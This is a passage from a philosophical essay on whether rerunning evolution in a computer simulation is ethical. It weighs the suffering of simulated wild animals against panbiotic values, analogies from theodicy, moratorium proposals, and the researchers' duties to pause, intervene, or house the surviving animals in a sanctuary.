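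This is a good reply for anyone who thinks killing an animal differs morally from not creating one. It is less convincing coming from a strict total utilitarian who believes wild animals have bad lives overall. That person's case against destroying habitats depends entirely on side effects such as those John and Sebo describe, and might disappear if those effects were small.

#### Life as a value in itself

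The chemist Michael Mautner uses what he calls panbiotic ethics to defend seeding planets with life. He values life for its own sake, in particular the cycle in which genes make proteins and proteins copy genes, and wants to maximise the amount of life over the whole future. He measures this amount in kilogram-years, so a tonne of living matter that lasts for a thousand years counts as a million kilogram-years. He also says that the quality of life matters and that we may wish to maximise conscious life.

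Mautner supports this by observing that living things behave as if their purpose were to survive and reproduce. Tomasik replies that this confuses two meanings of purpose. What organisms collectively tend to do is a fact of biology, and we can't infer from it what we should try to achieve.

Panbiotic ethics gives no reason to run such a simulation. A simulated fish contains no DNA, proteins or living matter, so a complete rerun of evolution would add zero kilogram-years of biomass. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe makes an ecocentric case for expanding into space, but she is concerned with continuing Earth's own ecosphere. A defender of reruns would need a broader view on which software can be alive and valuable even when it feels nothing. On that view, simulating plants and microbes would be as good as simulating animals, so the simulation would not need to include anything that could suffer.

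Some philosophers give weight to both welfare and nature. In *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, a reply to O'Brien, Sivula (2025) finds merit in O'Brien's argument that concern for the long-term future should include animals, and he also considers environmental values. But he has also warned that it could be reckless to risk creating vast amounts of suffering, which we know is bad, for the sake of living things or ecosystems that only plausibly have value in themselves.

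#### Waiting

Sandberg and Soryl (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, propose a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other worlds with life. Sandberg explains in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that they disagree about its value, with one leaning towards valuing life as such and the other towards valuing only how living beings feel. They can still agree on waiting because nobody knows what would evolve, seeding may be irreversible, and countries have no way to coordinate.

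The blog Centauri Dreams doubts that anyone set on seeding planets would refrain from doing so. It observes that all life involves suffering and that people still choose to live. That is true of people who can think about their lives and mostly find them worthwhile, but we can infer little from it about a larva that starves after a week.

According to the same blog, Sandberg and Soryl calculated that the expansion of the universe puts about a billion potentially habitable planets out of reach every year, so delaying panspermia means losing the chance to seed them. Delaying a rerun of evolution loses nothing comparable, since the history of life will be just as interesting in a thousand years and computers will probably be more efficient. The argument for a moratorium is therefore stronger for reruns than for panspermia, although a programmer can stop a run more easily than a sender can recall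 microbes.

### The simulator as creator

Tomasik notes that theologians ask why a good God would create so much cruelty in nature, and he thinks future humans should ask the same about any wildlife they create, including virtual wildlife. The comparison with God fits someone who programs a simulation better than someone who seeds a distant planet with microbes, because only the programmer also writes the laws of nature.

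Moritz (2014), in *Animal Suffering, Evolution, and the Origins of Evil*, reviews how religious thinkers have defended God against the charge of cruelty to animals. The philosopher Michael Ruse argues that natural selection is the only way for natural laws to produce complex adaptations, so God had no choice but to allow animal suffering. Moritz objects that this doesn't explain why God, creating the universe from nothing, chose such harsh laws.

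A programmer has less power than God and might not know whether a gentler design would work. But anyone who knows of one that would can't use Ruse's defence, and a programmer who has looked hard and found none can still choose not to create anything.

The biologist Jeffrey Schloss defends God differently, by arguing that selection doesn't require competition or early death. He attributes the deaths to limited resources. Natural selection may then be less responsible for them, but a programmer becomes harder to defend, because the programmer decides how much food the simulated world contains.

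Augustine blamed the suffering in nature on the first humans' sin. This can't justify a simulation in which animals would suffer for hundreds of millions of simulated years before any creature could sin. Moritz prefers a defence based on the freedom of creatures, in which wrongdoing began before humans, among animals that gradually became freer and more responsible for their actions. This defence might apply to some of the violence among simulated apes, but not to the starvation of a fish larva or the harm a worm does in a hare's gut.

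The 17th-century French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche argued that animals must be incapable of suffering, because God is just and animals have never sinned. Someone running the simulation could also claim that its animals feel nothing. That is the best defence available, and it could well be true, but it has to rest on evidence about the animals. Inferring it from the programmer's decency would repeat the mistake Malebranche made in inferring it from God's justice.

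Other Christians, including John Wesley, expected God to restore animals to life and compensate them for their suffering. A programmer could do this by saving a copy of each simulated animal when it died and giving it a good life later. If fish lived for one year on average, giving each of them one good year would take as much computation as the original simulation of the fish. But compensation wouldn't clearly excuse the harm, because someone who injures strangers and then pays them generously has still done wrong, particularly if the injury was unnecessary.

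### Duties once a run has begun

People who oppose new runs would still have to decide what to do about animals that already exist in one. A ban might come after a run has started, or researchers might discover halfway through a run that their simulated fish can probably feel.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Under his "principle of assuming the most", researchers should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) describes a talk in which he suggested that an experiment too painful for a real animal may also be too painful for its software copy.

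The animals in a rerun would not be copies of particular real animals, but researchers could borrow the rules that protect the most similar real ones. The European Union's 2010 directive on laboratory animals covers fish larvae from the time they start to feed themselves. It requires researchers to avoid death as the end of an experiment where possible and, apart from rare exceptions, forbids experiments likely to cause severe, lasting pain that cannot be relieved. If these rules applied to simulated animals, a faithful rerun would break them soon after the first fish began to feed themselves.

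#### Whether to intervene

Delon and Purves, in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, start from a provisional duty to reduce suffering in nature, which other values such as biodiversity or wildness may outweigh. They doubt that people can do much to reduce this suffering, because ecosystems are so complicated that helping one species may harm several others.

This problem is serious in a real forest but smaller in a computer. A programmer can copy the simulated world, feed the hares in one copy and see what happens, although the test creates more animals that might suffer. The programmer can also make changes that no ecologist could, such as switching off pain in every animal that is certain to die. Because people built the simulated ecosystem, wildness is hardly a reason to leave it alone.

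Programmers also have a stronger duty to help than a passer-by in a forest, because they put the animals in the simulation. They have reason to plan the help in advance and apply it consistently, since scientists might object that it would ruin the data. Scientists could then allow for it in the results.

#### Newer proposals for digital minds

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) says that organisations should develop conscious AI systems only if doing so contributes significantly to understanding AI consciousness or preventing the mistreatment of conscious AI, and only with effective ways to minimise suffering. Rerunning evolution to satisfy curiosity about aliens would fail the first requirement.

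They also recommend proceeding in phases, which would suit a rerun. Researchers could pause whenever a new kind of nervous system evolved, test the animals for signs of sentience and continue only if the results were reassuring.

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. A similar exit for simulated animals, such as a place they could enter to stop existing, would protect them only if selection couldn't change their willingness to use it. Animals that used it before breeding would leave no descendants, so later generations would evolve to avoid it, however bad their lives were.

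#### Whether to stop

Stopping a program differs from killing an animal. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg explains that death is usually bad partly because it may involve suffering and partly because it ends experience irreversibly. A paused animal doesn't suffer, and it can later continue exactly where it left off. Researchers who suspect that their animals are in pain therefore have a strong reason to pause the simulation at once, since the animals lose nothing while the researchers investigate.

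Whether to delete the animals is a separate decision. Deletion would deprive them of something if their lives would have been good, but spare them if their lives would have been bad. The researchers could avoid that choice by moving the survivors to a simulated sanctuary with plenty of food, no predators and no breeding. Keeping 10^15 fish there for ten years would take about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, not counting their surroundings. That is about a thirty-millionth of Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for the rerun, so anyone with enough computing power for the rerun could also keep its last generation in the sanctuary.

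In deciding whether to stop a run early, the researchers should compare only the remaining suffering with the remaining benefit. The suffering so far has happened whatever they decide, so avoiding its "waste" is not a reason to continue. This comparison could favour finishing a run that was clearly about to succeed, but with hard steps, they might be unable to tell whether success was a thousand simulated years away or a billion.

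If intelligent creatures did evolve, deleting them without their agreement would be very hard to distinguish from murder. The researchers could ask them whether they wanted the simulation to continue. Their answer would matter a great deal for their own future, but they couldn't consent on behalf of other simulated animals, such as fish.
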